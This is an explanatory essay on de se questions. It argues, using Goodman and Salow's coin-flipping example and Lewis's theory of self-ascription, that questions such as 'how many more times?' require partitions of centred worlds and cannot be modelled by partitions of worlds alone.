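# De se questions, and why partitions of worlds alone cannot model them

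## What does it mean to model a question as a partition of worlds?

A de se ("about oneself") question is one whose answer depends on the asker's own place in the world as well as on what happens in the world. For example, the answer to "What time is it?" depends on when one asks. The answer to a de dicto question, such as "In what year did the Berlin Wall fall?", depends only on how history goes. Logicians and linguists usually model a de dicto question by dividing the possible histories of the world into classes, one for each answer. In an appendix to *Knowledge from Probability* (2021), a paper on how people can know things they have not observed, the philosophers Jeremy Goodman and Bernhard Salow noted that some natural questions do not fit this model, such as how many more times someone will flip a coin.

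### Worlds, propositions and evidence

A possible world is a complete way things could go, from beginning to end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* compares possible worlds to the volumes of a giant library, each containing the complete history of one possible reality. The actual world is the volume that describes ours. Although these histories are complete, no page is labeled "now" and no character is labeled "me".

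A model of a question can leave out details of the world that don't matter to it. If someone wonders who the next mayor of Vienna will be, for example, the model doesn't need to include whether the mayor is left-handed. Goodman and Salow use simplified stand-ins for worlds, which they call states. A state specifies only how things are in the respects that matter to the case.

A proposition is then the set of worlds in which it is true. The proposition that it rains in Vienna on 1 May 2030 is the set of all worlds in which it does. "A and B" is the overlap of A and B, "not A" is the set of worlds outside A, and A entails B when every A-world is also a B-world. Two sentences that are true in exactly the same worlds express the same proposition, so on this model a person who believes one must believe the other, however hard the equivalence is to spot. The model therefore suits an idealised reasoner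 who misses no logical consequences.

An agent's evidence can also be modelled as a set of worlds, those compatible with what the agent has observed. Before the agent looks out of the window on 1 May, this set includes both rainy and dry worlds. Looking outside removes one kind. Goodman and Salow count a person's evidence as part of what that person knows, and nobody can know a falsehood, so in their models the set always contains the actual state.

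### From answers to cells

Groenendijk and Stokhof's *Questions* starts from three postulates that the philosopher Charles Hamblin laid down in 1958: an answer is a statement; the possible answers to a question exclude one another and together exhaust the possibilities; and to know what a question means is to know what would count as an answer to it. Because the answers exclude one another and exhaust the possibilities, each world belongs to exactly one answer.

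Mathematicians call such a division a partition. *Partitioning Logical Space* (Groenendijk and Stokhof 1990) defines it as a collection of non-empty, non-overlapping sets that together cover the whole. Each set, called a cell, is one possible complete answer. By the third postulate, the partition is the meaning of the question. This is why someone can fully understand a question without knowing its answer. They know what the cells are, but not which one contains the actual world.

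Jeroen Groenendijk and Martin Stokhof had built their theory on this idea in their joint doctoral thesis, *Studies on the Semantics of Questions and the Pragmatics of Answers* (1984). Hamblin's own later theory, from 1973, allowed possible answers to overlap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions* gives the example "Who is coming for dinner tonight?" Hamblin would have counted both "Paul is coming" and "Nina is coming" as possible answers, and both can be true. On the partition theory, the complete answer has to be exhaustive, as in "Only Paul and Nina are coming".

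One can also build the partition by putting two worlds in the same cell exactly when the question has the same complete true answer in both. Having the same answer is an equivalence relation (every world matches itself, if one world matches another then the second matches the first, and two worlds that match a third match each other), and every equivalence relation sorts its objects into a partition. David Lewis treated subject matters in a similar way. For instance, two worlds agree about the seventeenth century when their seventeenth centuries are exact duplicates, even if their eighteenth centuries differ.

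The question "Does it rain in Vienna on 1 May 2030?" has two cells, the worlds where it does and the worlds where it does not. "On how many of the first seven days of that month does it rain in Vienna?" has eight, one for each number from 0 to 7. "On which of those days does it rain?" has 2<sup>7</sup>, or 128, since each day can be wet or dry. One question is finer than another when each of its cells lies inside a cell of the other, so that a complete answer to the finer question settles the coarser one. The 128-cell question is finer than both of the others in this sense. An answer to the "how many" question settles whether it rains on 1 May only if the count is 0 or 7, and an answer about 1 May never settles the count. Together, these two coarser questions divide the worlds into fourteen cells, two for each count from 1 to 6 and one each for 0 and 7.

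The partition model easily accommodates evidence and partial answers. If the agent learns that it rained on at least five of the seven days, five of the eight cells drop out, and those for 5, 6 and 7 remain. Groenendijk and Stokhof restrict a question to the worlds an agent's information leaves open, and the agent has a complete answer when all the remaining worlds lie in one cell. On this model, questions with the same partition are the same question. "How many days are wet?" and "How many days are dry?" have different numbers as answers, but they divide the worlds in the same way.

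The partition theory has trouble with some questions. "Where can I buy an Italian newspaper?" seems to have several equally good answers, but the theory allows only one complete true answer per world. Conditional questions can also be a problem. If the answers to "If Ann is coming, will Bill come as well?" are themselves conditionals, then on the usual logical reading both are true in every world where Ann doesn't come, so they overlap and do not form a partition. More recent theories, known as inquisitive semantics, do not require answers to exclude one another and keep partitions as a special case.

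None of this affects a plain "how many" question about a definite collection of events. In each world the answer is one number, and the worlds with the same number form one cell, so the partition theory ought to work best for questions of this sort.

### Flipping for Heads

In Goodman and Salow's example Flipping for Heads, someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads and then never flips it again. An agent knows this arrangement and watches the flips.

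The number of the flip on which the coin lands heads is enough to describe how the experiment goes. So the states are 1, 2, 3 and so on without end, where state *n* means "heads on flip *n*". To reach state *n*, the coin must land tails *n* − 1 times and then heads once. Each of these *n* results has probability 1/2, so state *n* has probability 1/2<sup>*n*</sup>. States 1, 2 and 3 have probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, and the probabilities of all the states sum to 1. An endless run of tails is conceivable, but it has probability zero and the model leaves it out.

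Before the first flip, the agent's evidence is the set of all the states. One tail removes state 1, a second removes state 2, and after *x* tails the evidence is the set {*x* + 1, *x* + 2, …}. Two tails in a row had a prior probability of 1/4, so an agent who has seen them divides the old probability of each remaining state by 1/4. State 3 rises from 1/8 to 1/2, and state 4 from 1/16 to 1/4. After every tail, the remaining states again have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, because the coin is fair and the flips are independent.

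The question "How many times in total will the flipper flip the coin?" has a different answer in each state, so each state has its own cell. "On which flip does the coin land heads?" gives the same partition, and so does "How many tails will there be?", since there is always one fewer tail than there are flips. Coarser questions put several states in the same cell. "Will it all be over within three flips?" has the cells {1, 2, 3}, with probability 7/8, and {4, 5, 6, …}, with probability 1/8. "Will the total be an even number?" has one cell for the even states, with probability 1/3, and one for the odd states, with probability 2/3.

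The case is based on a puzzle about knowledge from Dorr, Goodman and Hawthorne's *Knowing Against the Odds*. A thousand fair coins are lined up, and someone flips them in order until one lands heads or the coins run out. It seems that you can know in advance that the flipper will never reach the thousandth coin, since that would take 999 tails in a row. But then there must be a first coin that you know the flipper will not reach. For all you know, the flipper will reach the coin just before it. Yet you know that this coin, though fair, will not land tails, because if it did, the flipper would go on to the next one.

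Dorr and colleagues accept this odd result. The alternative is to deny that you know anything about the thousandth coin, and they argue that this would require denying most ordinary knowledge of the future, such as knowing that a particular maple leaf will have fallen by February.

### Why belief might depend on a question

If people can reasonably believe things that their evidence does not guarantee, a theory has to specify which things. Goodman and Salow reject the idea that it can do this just by ranking worlds by probability and letting the agent disbelieve the improbable ones, partly because natural ways of describing worlds often make them all equally probable. For example, every exact sequence of heads and tails in a hundred flips of a fair coin has the same probability, 1/2<sup>100</sup>, so ranking the sequences gives no ground for believing anything. But if the sequences are grouped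 by number of heads, the groups differ enormously in probability. Exactly fifty heads has a probability of about 8 per cent, while no heads still has 1/2<sup>100</sup>. Relative to the question "How many heads?", then, an agent has good reason to believe that the number will be near fifty.

On the question-relative view of belief, what a person counts as believing depends on which possibilities the question at hand distinguishes. Goodman and Salow credit earlier versions of this view to Seth Yalcin, who argued in 2018 that belief is sensitive to questions, and to Hannes Leitgeb, in *The Stability Theory of Belief* (2014). In Goodman and Salow's version, the conversational context supplies a question, and the agent believes that the true answer is among the most probable ones, with enough answers included for their total probability to reach a fixed threshold.

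Suppose ten people each flip a fair coin once per round until it lands heads, and the threshold for belief is 75 per cent. Relative to the question "How long until every coin has landed heads?", the agent believes that it will take between three and six rounds, but leaves open any total number of tails from 2 to 50. Relative to "How many tails will there be in total?", the agent believes that there will be between 5 and 14, but leaves open that the flipping will last as long as fifteen rounds. The agent's beliefs differ only because the question does, since the evidence and the probabilities are the same in both cases.

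Goodman and Salow have a further reason for wanting this flexibility. They hold that whatever a person believes must be highly probable, and that a person who believes several things also believes that all of them are true. These demands can conflict. The chance that a coin lands heads at least once in seven flips is 127/128, which is high enough for belief on most accounts, but the chance that each of a hundred coins does so is only about 46 per cent. On their view, a person can hold each of the hundred beliefs relative to a question about that coin, without holding all of them relative to any single question.

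The drawback is that a theory of belief now needs an account of where the question comes from, which Goodman and Salow leave as an urgent problem. The gap matters because some questions make belief, and even knowledge, seem too easy to come by. Relative to "Will this ticket win?", someone who holds one ticket in a lottery of a million counts as knowing that it will lose, provided that it does lose. Goodman and Salow recognise that critics may object to such easy knowledge, and one reply they mention is that no context supplies a question of that kind.

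If belief does depend on the question, it matters which questions a model can represent. An onlooker who has just seen the coin land tails twice might wonder how many times the flipper will flip it in total, or how many *more* times. Both answers are whole numbers, and an onlooker who has kept count can get the second from the first by subtraction. "How many times in total?" is a partition of the states, with a cell for each number. According to Goodman and Salow, "how many more times?" is not a partition of the states, and they represent it by dividing up centred worlds, each of which is a world together with a place in it.

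## Why does "how many more times?" match no partition of worlds?

Suppose the coin lands tails four times and then heads, so the flipper flips it five times in all. After the second flip, an onlooker wonders how many more there will be, and the answer is three. After the third flip, the answer to the same question is two. Both moments are in the same world, so the question has two different true answers there.

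No partition of worlds matches "how many more times?", because a partition puts a history with five flips in one cell and so gives it only one answer. Putting that history in the cell for "three more" gives the wrong answer after the third flip, and putting it in the cell for "two more" gives the wrong answer after the second. A cell for "three more after the second flip, two more after the third, and so on" would be correct at both moments, but it is the same cell as "five flips in total". An onlooker who has lost count could know that this is the right cell without knowing how many flips remain.

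Goodman and Salow give this argument briefly in their 2021 appendix. They distinguish the two moments by the onlooker's evidence, which includes the number of flips so far: two at the first moment and three at the second. In their model, the first centred world is state 5 together with the evidence {3, 4, 5, …}, and the second is state 5 together with the evidence {4, 5, 6, …}. In general, if the coin lands heads on flip *n* and the onlooker has seen *x* tails, *n* − *x* flips remain, and the state determines *n* but not *x*.

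### A test for de dicto questions

The argument generalises. If a question has an answer at every centred world, a partition of worlds can model it exactly when it has the same answer at any two centred worlds with the same history.

A partition of worlds models a question if two centred worlds have the same answer exactly when their histories lie in the same cell. If some partition does this, centred worlds with the same history must have the same answer, because each history lies in only one cell. Conversely, if centred worlds with the same history always have the same answer, then each history has a single answer, and sorting the histories by answer gives a partition that models the question. So a single pair of centred worlds with the same history but different answers rules out every partition of worlds.

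*Epistemic modals, relativism and assertion* (Egan 2007), a paper on what people mean by "might", makes a similar distinction between propositions. Egan represents a centred world as a world, a time and an individual, and a proposition as a set of centred worlds. Egan calls a proposition "boring" if, for each world, it contains either all of that world's centred worlds or none of them, and "interesting" otherwise. "The coin lands heads on flip five" is boring, since it holds at every point in the five-flip history. "There will be three more flips" is interesting, since it holds after the second flip but not after the third. A question matches a partition of worlds when all of its answers are boring.

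To see the test at work, suppose the five flips take place on 1 May 2030, at 11:50, 11:55, 12:05, 12:10 and 12:15. Here are the answers to four questions at three places in that history:

| Question | 11:57, after flip 2 | 12:07, after flip 3 | 12:12, after flip 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many flips are there in total? | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| How many come after the third flip? | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| How many come after noon on 1 May 2030? | 3 | 3 | 3 |
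| How many come after now? | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The first three questions pass because each keeps the same answer within each history, including this one, but the fourth fails. The question about the third flip gives a partition in which states 1, 2 and 3 share the cell for "none" and every later state has its own cell.

The noon question is a partition of worlds but not of the simple states 1, 2, 3 and so on, because those states don't record when the flips happen. If the flipper had started at nine in the morning, all five flips would have come before noon. To model the question, we have to add times to the states. The question also needs a date to pass the test. In ordinary speech, "How many flips come after noon?" means noon today, so the answer is three if someone asks on 1 May and zero if they ask on 2 May.

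The test is whether a question's answer changes over time, whatever words the question contains. The answer to "How many flips are there, counting those already made and those still to come?" is always five, despite the words "already" and "still". "Is it raining in Vienna?" has no word like "now", but its answer changes with the weather because the present tense ties the question to the time of asking.

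Making the partition finer does not help. The finest partition gives each world its own cell and corresponds to the question "What is the whole history of the world?" A complete answer to that question settles every question that a partition of worlds can model. But someone could read the complete history, learn that there are five flips, and still not know how many have already happened, because, as Egan puts it, fixing which world is actual doesn't fix which time is present.

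### Adding more to the history

Adding times to the states was enough for the noon question, so a natural next step is to add something for "How many more times?" too.

Adding a clock does not solve the problem. Suppose there is one on the wall behind the flipper, and the states describe everything it shows. The five-flip history then includes the clock showing 11:57 and, ten minutes later, 12:07. It includes both readings whether it is now 11:57 or 12:07. The onlooker needs to know which reading is the present one, and a complete history does not mark any of its moments as present.

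Another idea is to add everything the onlooker will ever observe. This looks more promising, because the onlooker's evidence distinguishes the two centred worlds. There is also an independent reason to do it, which Goodman and Salow illustrate in *Belief revision normalized* with a case about a party. Alex and Carole will both come if they can find a babysitter, and otherwise they will flip a coin to decide who comes. Everyone else has arrived when the doorbell rings, and the host is about to look through the peephole and see either Alex or Carole.

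Suppose we model this with three states: both come (probability 10 per cent), only Alex comes (45 per cent), and only Carole comes (45 per cent). If the host sees Alex, the state in which only Carole comes is ruled out, and the probability that both have come rises to 10/55, or about 18 per cent. Seeing Carole would raise it by the same amount. So whoever was at the door, the host would become more confident that they had found a babysitter, which makes no sense. With a threshold for belief of 90 per cent, the host would start out believing that they had not found one, and would have to give up this belief after looking.

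The host learns that Alex was the one at the door, and it is a mistake to treat this as learning only that Alex has come. If both had come, the host could as easily have seen Carole. The remedy is to split the state in which both come into two, one for each person the host might see, with a probability of 5 per cent each. Seeing Alex leaves the state in which only Alex comes, at 45 per cent, and one of the states in which both come, at 5 per cent, so the probability that both have come stays at 10 per cent.

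Goodman and Salow conclude that a state should settle what the agent will discover. In their terms, it should settle the agent's evidential trajectory, meaning all the bodies of evidence the agent has at some time in that state. If the agent never forgets anything, each new body of evidence lies inside the one before. Every state can then settle a trajectory exactly when the bodies of evidence are nested, meaning that whenever two of them share a state, one contains the other. This is because two bodies of evidence that share a state both belong to that state's trajectory, so the earlier contains the later. Conversely, if nestedness holds, a state's trajectory is all the bodies of evidence that contain it, ordered from largest to smallest. The three-state model of the party violates nestedness, because the evidence from seeing Alex and the evidence from seeing Carole share the state in which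 both come, and neither contains the other.

The model of Flipping for Heads already satisfies nestedness as long as the onlooker simply watches, since {1, 2, 3, …} contains {2, 3, 4, …}, which contains {3, 4, 5, …}, and so on. State 5 belongs to exactly five of these sets, so it determines everything the onlooker will have observed at each stage before the coin lands heads. But the answer to "How many more times?" is five at the first stage, then four, three, two and one. The whole trajectory is the same at every stage, so knowing it is not enough for the onlooker to work out which stage they have reached.

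The coin model does sometimes need richer states. Suppose the onlooker might instead leave the room and later learn that the flipping ended within seven flips. This evidence, {1, …, 7}, overlaps with what a watcher knows after two tails, {3, 4, 5, …}, and neither set contains the other. Goodman and Salow solve this by dividing the states according to whether the agent watches or waits for the report. This restores nestedness, but within the state "five flips, watched", the number of flips to come still falls from five to one.

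The same problem arises for anything else we might add to a world. A fact about the whole history is the same after the second flip as after the third, so adding it leaves the two moments in one cell. If we add something that differs between the two moments, such as the onlooker's current evidence, the result changes as time passes, which makes it a centred world. Goodman and Salow's 2021 paper does use the word "world" for a state paired with a body of evidence, but a footnote adds that readers who want to keep the word for something unchanging can say "centered world" instead. So the claim that no partition of worlds matches the question is about worlds in the unchanging sense.

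### Fixing a date

We could also leave the worlds as they are and change the question. After the second flip, the onlooker might ask "How many flips come after the second?" This passes the test. In the five-flip history its answer is always three, so it has the same answer as "How many more times?" only between the second flip and the third.

Goodman and Salow consider the same substitution for a radioactive atom that will decay at some unknown time. "How long after its creation will the atom decay?" is a de dicto question, and it matches "How long from now will the atom decay?" only at the moment of creation. If the atom decays after fifteen months, the answer to the first question is always fifteen months, but nine months after its creation, the answer to the second is six months.

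A person can also know the answer to a dated question without knowing the answer to the undated one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) retells John Perry's example of a professor who wants to be on time for a department meeting and correctly believes that it starts at noon. At noon he is sitting motionless in his office, and then he suddenly gets up. He believed all along that the meeting starts at noon, but he has only just come to believe that it starts *now*. Cases like this motivated David Lewis's theory that belief concerns centred worlds and not just worlds.

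But an onlooker who knows the time can use a dated question without losing anything. Once *x* is known to be two, the answer *n* − *x* depends only on *n*, which is a fact about the history. So for someone who has just counted two tails, "How many more times?", "How many flips come after the second?" and "How many times in total?" all divide the remaining states 3, 4, 5 and so on in the same way, with one state in each cell. The five-flip argument therefore does not show that the onlooker is wondering about some extra fact that the history leaves out, because the history and one's place in it together always determine the answer.

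For coarser questions, the cells of the matching dated question change from one flip to the next. After two tails, "Will it be over within three more flips?" amounts to asking whether it will be over by the fifth flip, with cells {3, 4, 5} and {6, 7, 8, …}. After three tails, it amounts to asking whether it will be over by the sixth, with cells {4, 5, 6} and {7, 8, 9, …}.

The argument also assumes that the onlooker asks the same question twice, but the repeated wording doesn't establish this. Egan discusses the sentence "My pants are on fire". If it expressed the same centred proposition whoever said it, and listeners came to believe what speakers assert, then the henchman of a villain who shouted it would turn the fire extinguisher on himself. Egan therefore accepts the usual view that the sentence expresses different propositions about the world when different people say it. Similarly,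 someone who says "How many more times?" aloud after the second flip might be asking how many flips come after the second.

Egan counts the belief that one's own pants are on fire as a paradigm case of a belief about one's own place, and Goodman and Salow's example concerns what an onlooker wonders, not what they say. An onlooker who watches the coin land tails again and again seems to keep wondering the same thing, while the answer goes down by one with each flip. To avoid the conclusion that this question matches no partition of worlds, one would have to say that the onlooker wonders about a new de dicto question after every flip.

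## How did Lewis account for thoughts about one's own place?

After each tail, an onlooker seems to wonder the same thing as before, how many more flips there will be, even though the answer has changed. If so, what the onlooker wonders about cannot be a set of worlds. The philosopher David Lewis proposed an alternative in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se* (1979).

Lewis asked what kind of thing people believe, know and want. The usual answer was propositions, which he took to be sets of worlds, and he had given this answer himself until recently. Having a single kind of object for all these attitudes is useful because beliefs and desires jointly cause what people do, and we explain how by describing the logical relations between their objects. Lewis still wanted a single kind of object, but he argued that it should be properties, such as being wealthy or being lost in a library. In his view,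 properties can do everything that propositions can, and they also work in some cases where propositions fail.

### The two gods

Lewis imagines two gods who inhabit the same world. One lives on top of the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on top of the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Both know exactly which world they inhabit, but neither knows which of the two gods they are. The argument from this case runs as follows:

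1. Each god knows every true proposition, because each knows exactly which world is actual.
2. Neither god knows whether they live on the tallest mountain or on the coldest.
3. So each god lacks some knowledge.
4. Someone who knows every true proposition cannot lack knowledge of a true proposition.
5. So the knowledge that each god lacks is not knowledge of a proposition.

One could resist the argument by denying that the gods know every true proposition. Haecceitists hold that two worlds can be qualitatively identical and differ only in which individual is which. They could say that there is a world V just like the gods' world, W, except that the gods have traded places. A god who doesn't know which mountain they live on would then not know whether W or V is actual.

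Lewis replies that the gods could know this too. Suppose the god on the tallest mountain knows that the actual world is W. W has two mountains, and for all this god knows, they could live on either. If they say "I am on the tallest mountain", they express a proposition that is true in W and false in V, and they already know it. If the god on the coldest mountain said the same words, they would express a proposition that is false in W. A god who doesn't know which god they are doesn't know which of these propositions their own words express.

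Another doubt is whether anyone could be in the gods' position. Lewis thinks this is surely possible. He suggests that the gods might have an equally perfect view of every part of their world, and so be unable to tell where they are looking from. But gods who know everything about their world also know what each god is thinking and seeing. If their thoughts differed, each could work out which god he was by finding the one who is thinking *this*. The case therefore seems to need two gods whose thoughts and experiences are alike.

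The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many such cases face this difficulty. In one of John Perry's examples, an amnesiac called Rudolf Lingens is lost in the Stanford library. He reads a detailed account of the library and even a biography of himself, but still doesn't know who or where he is. But if Lingens takes himself to be the only bearded man in a plaid shirt reading that biography, he can find out where he is by learning where that man is. To keep him ignorant, we have to add a second such man reading the same book somewhere else. Our intuitions about these cases become harder to trust as the cases become stranger.

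Lewis answers that facts from books help Lingens only because he already has beliefs about his own situation, such as what he himself is seeing, and that these are not beliefs in propositions. But someone who doubts that any beliefs are non-propositional will not grant that Lingens has such beliefs, so the argument here relies more on Lewis's theory than on a clear intuition about the case.

### Differences in behaviour

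Other examples from Perry do not require anyone to know everything. Perry once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. The trail grew thicker with each trip around the counter. Perry finally realised that he was the shopper he was trying to catch, and stopped and rearranged the torn sack in his cart.

The example supports two arguments. The argument from ignorance is that Perry had something left to learn, even if he already believed every relevant proposition about the shopper with the torn sack. He might have believed that John Perry was making the mess, if he had forgotten that he was John Perry. The argument from difference is that something must explain why Perry stopped, and a belief he had all along cannot explain it. A belief that everyone else in the shop might share cannot explain it either, since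 the others would not have started rearranging their own carts.

The argument from difference applies to ordinary cases. If a bear attacks one of two hikers, both may agree about who is under attack, but one curls up into a ball while the other runs for help. The professor who believed all along that the meeting starts at noon, but gets up only when he realises that it starts now, differs in the same way from his earlier self. So would an onlooker who knew that there would be exactly five flips and wanted to film only the last. They would believe throughout that the fifth flip was the last, but would reach for the camera only when they came to believe that one flip was left.

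Lewis also argues from cases where two people believe the same thing. Perry's madman Heimson believes that he is David Hume, the eighteenth-century philosopher, and Hume believed that he was Hume. Heimson's head might match Hume's in every way relevant to what he believes. Lewis thinks they then share a belief in an important sense, because the main reason to assign objects to beliefs is to describe states of the head and their effects. But Hume was right and Heimson is wrong. They are part of the same world, so if they believed the same proposition, both would be right or both would be wrong.

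The same can happen to one person at two times. Suppose an onlooker thinks "three flips are left" after the second of five flips, loses count, and thinks it again after the third. The belief seems to be the same both times, but it is true only the first time.

### Believing as self-ascribing a property

Lewis proposed that to believe something is to ascribe a property to oneself, or to "self-ascribe" it. Hume and Heimson both self-ascribe the property of being Hume, but only Hume has it. The shopper comes to self-ascribe the property of making a mess. Each god lacks a true self-ascription. The god on the tallest mountain, for example, does not self-ascribe the property of living there.

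For Lewis, a property is the set of all possible individuals that have it, and whether an individual has it can depend on what the rest of its world is like. He can therefore treat every belief in a proposition as a self-ascription. To believe that a certain glue dissolves in acetone is to self-ascribe the property of inhabiting a world where it does.

Each proposition corresponds to exactly one such property. If two different propositions corresponded to the same one, there would be a world where one proposition is true and the other is false, and everyone in that world would both have and lack the property. So we lose nothing by replacing propositions with properties. But some properties, such as living on the tallest mountain, correspond to no proposition, because some inhabitants of a world have them and others do not.

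Lewis pictures all possible individuals as one population spread across worlds, space and time. When people believe a proposition, they place themselves in a part of this population that includes, for each world, either all of its inhabitants or none. When Perry realises that he is making a mess, he places himself among the messy shoppers, whose worlds also contain tidy ones.

We can describe the same beliefs with centred worlds. Lewis credits the idea to the philosopher W. V. Quine, who considered a cat that wants to escape from a dog by getting onto a roof. In a world with many similar cats, one may be safe on a roof while another is in a dog's jaws, so the cat can neither simply want nor simply fear that world. Quine's suggestion was to mark a point in each world, so that the cat wants the worlds centred on a cat on a roof and fears the worlds centred on a cat in a dog's jaws. (Quine did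 not adopt this theory in the end.)

Lewis notes that we could mark an individual in a world instead of a point. We can then convert any property into the set of centred worlds whose marked individual has it, and any set of centred worlds into the property of being the marked individual in one of them. Each conversion undoes the other, so it makes no difference whether we say people believe properties or sets of centred worlds. The properties that correspond to propositions become the sets Egan calls boring.

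### Stages of a person

Lewis's account applies to "how many more?" only if it covers beliefs about what time it is. Lewis counts only properties that a thing simply has or lacks, not those it has at some times and lacks at others. An onlooker who watches the whole experiment is present when three flips remain and also when two remain. If the believer were the whole person, extended through time, there would be no single answer for them to believe.

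Lewis therefore suggests that we sometimes treat a momentary stage of a person as the believer. His example is an insomniac who lies awake through the night of 13–14 February 1978, wondering what time it is. The insomniac's state of mind hardly changes, so nothing in it reveals the hour. He knows what sort of world he lives in, where he spends this night, and that he spends it awake. But his 3:49 a.m. stage does not self-ascribe the property of being at 3:49 a.m.

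The account doesn't depend on the disputed view that people are made up of momentary stages. We can instead treat the whole person as the believer and mark both an individual and a time in each centred world. A stage determines a world, a person and a time, so the two descriptions divide up the possibilities in the same way.

Desires can also concern one's place in time. Lewis wrote the paper while he was dealing with graduate admissions, and he looked forward to sitting by the fire the following Wednesday and thinking "Thank goodness that's over!" He would not be pleased merely to live in a world where the work ends on a certain date, because he already lived in such a world while he was writing. His later stage would want the property of being located after the end of admissions, and would believe it had that property.

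### From believing to wondering

Lewis says that to wonder is to lack knowledge, and that his account covers any attitude that amounts to a lack of belief, knowledge or desire. If we combine his theory with the partition theory of questions, we can extend it to treat a question as a partition of centred worlds, though he does not say this in the paper.

If the things people believe are properties, the possible answers to a question can be properties too. For "How many more times will the flipper flip the coin?", they are the properties of being at a moment with no flips to come, with one flip to come, with two, and so on. Exactly one of these is true of each stage, so they divide the centred worlds into cells. The cell for "three more" includes the stage after the second flip in the five-flip world and the stage after the third flip in the six-flip world. The stages of the five-flip world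 fall into several cells.

The extension also fills a gap in Lewis's brief remark about wondering. Someone fast asleep doesn't know what time it is, but isn't wondering about it. The insomniac might wonder what time it is, or only whether it is nearly morning. The partition specifies which distinctions the person cares about, and they know the answer when every centred world compatible with what they know lies in the same cell.

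On this account, an onlooker can wonder about the same question after every flip, because the partition stays the same while the onlooker's place in it changes. Lewis's treatment of Hume and Heimson gives a reason to describe the case this way. If we assign objects to attitudes to describe states of the head, then an onlooker who is in the same state of mind after the second and third flips should be wondering the same thing both times.

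### Can self-ascription go unexplained?

Lewis uses self-ascription throughout his theory but does not define it. Richard Holton argues in *Primitive Self-Ascription* (2015) that much recent discussion has overlooked this, especially when people restate the theory in terms of centred worlds. Self-ascribing a property takes more than ascribing it to someone who happens to be oneself. In an example Lewis takes from the philosopher David Kaplan, a man watches his own reflection without recognising it and sees that the man he is watching has his pants on fire. He ascribes burning pants to a man who is himself, but he has not yet self-ascribed them.

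Lewis cannot explain self-ascription as a special case of ascribing a property to someone, because he explains ascribing properties to others in terms of self-ascription. Kaplan's man, for example, ascribes burning pants to the man in the glass by self-ascribing the property of watching a man whose pants are on fire. Holton concludes that self-ascription must be a basic notion that we cannot analyse, and objects that this requires an almost Cartesian starting point. Wüstholz (2017), in *De Se Beliefs, Self-Ascription, and Primitiveness*, agrees that the notion must be primitive, because the common explanations of it are circular, question-begging or epistemically problematic.

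This may not be a special weakness of Lewis's theory. On the standard theory, people believe whatever is true in every world compatible with their beliefs, and this compatibility is also undefined. Lewis replaces worlds with centred worlds. We can read "self-ascription" as a name for the resulting belief relation, not for an extra mental act of thinking about oneself. A belief is then true when the believer's own centred world is in the set believed. Anyone who rejects Lewis's theory only because it takes belief for granted should also reject the standard one.

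Jackson and Stoljar give another reply in *Understanding self-ascription*. They separate Lewis's proposal about beliefs about oneself from his proposal about beliefs about particular things, such as believing of Hume that he was noble. They argue that the second proposal is not central to the theory, and that only that proposal raises the questions of whether self-ascription is a mysterious primitive and whether all our beliefs are really about ourselves. In any case, extending the theory to questions requires only sets of centred worlds, not an analysis of how a person comes to believe one.

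### Worlds without the believer

Nolan's *Selfless Desires* (2005) raises a different objection, about desires. A character called Sadsack wants never to have existed. On Lewis's theory, Sadsack wants to have the property of not existing, but no possible individual has that property. So on this theory the desire is impossible to satisfy, even though Sadsack doesn't exist in many possible worlds.

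The objection applies to ordinary people as well as to unusual ones like Sadsack. Many people prefer that the Axis powers lose the Second World War even in worlds where those people are never born. Lewis treats this preference as a desire to live in a world where the Axis loses, but that desire does not rank worlds where one does not live. Lewis compared a saintly crusader, who wants to live in a world without avoidable misery, with a snob who wants to live in a better part of town. Nolan replies that the crusader wants there to be no avoidable misery, whether or not the crusader exists.

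Nolan argues that the difference affects what people regret, and sometimes what they do, even though people who are making a decision already know that they exist. For example, Sadsack might pay a charlatan who claims to have a time machine that could erase him.

Turner (2009), in *Fitting Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, defends the property theory by distinguishing between having a property *in* a world, which requires existing there, and having it *at* a world. An individual has a property at a world if the proposition formed by combining the individual with the property is true there. Combining Sadsack with non-existence gives the proposition that Sadsack does not exist, which is true at many worlds, so many worlds satisfy his desire not to exist. Combining anyone with the property of being such that there is world peace gives the proposition that there is world peace. The wish for peace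 can therefore favour one world over another even if the wisher exists in neither.

Some philosophers will insist that non-existence is not a genuine property, or that only things that exist in a world can have properties there. To accommodate them, Turner proposes replacing properties with functions that assign each individual a proposition. Hume and Heimson can then still share a belief that only Hume holds truly, as Lewis needed. Neil Feit has also defended the theory against Nolan.

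Nolan accepts that Lewis's treatment is more plausible for beliefs than for desires, and the problem hardly affects the coin case. An onlooker who wonders how many more flips there will be exists at the time of wondering, and so does the marked individual in every centred world the onlooker considers.

### Agreeing with someone else

Beliefs about one's place raise a further problem when people communicate them. Suppose an onlooker writes "three more" in a letter after the second flip, and a friend reads it after the third. If the friend self-ascribes the same property as the writer, they will be wrong. To agree with the writer, the friend has to believe that there are two more flips. So on the property theory, agreeing with someone cannot just be self-ascribing the same property.

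Some defenders of the theory reply that a hearer should adopt a different property, one that takes account of how the hearer is related to the speaker. But Caie and Ninan (2025), in *First-Person Propositions*, argue that agents who do not know who they are may be unable to know, of any property, that believing it would amount to agreeing with someone else. The theory then implies that many beliefs cannot be communicated, and Caie and Ninan see no sign of such limits in practice. On their view, people believe propositions, and we can explain self-ascription in terms of those beliefs.

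## How is the question represented once places are added to worlds?

On Lewis's theory, the answers to "How many more times will the flipper flip the coin?" can be sets of centred worlds. The theory does not settle which of these answers an onlooker should believe after seeing two tails. Goodman and Salow (2021) give a rule for this, which they apply in the main text to questions that divide up states and extend in an appendix to questions that divide up centred worlds.

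### Centred worlds as pairs

The model has a set of states, S, and a collection of possible bodies of evidence. In Flipping for Heads, E<sub>*x*</sub> is a watcher's evidence after *x* tails, so E<sub>0</sub> is {1, 2, 3, …} and E<sub>2</sub> is {3, 4, 5, …}.

We can write a centred world as a pair (*s*, E), where E is a body of evidence that contains the state *s*. The pair (5, E<sub>2</sub>) is the point after two tails in the five-flip history. There is no pair (5, E<sub>5</sub>), because someone who has seen five tails cannot be in a history where the fifth flip lands heads.

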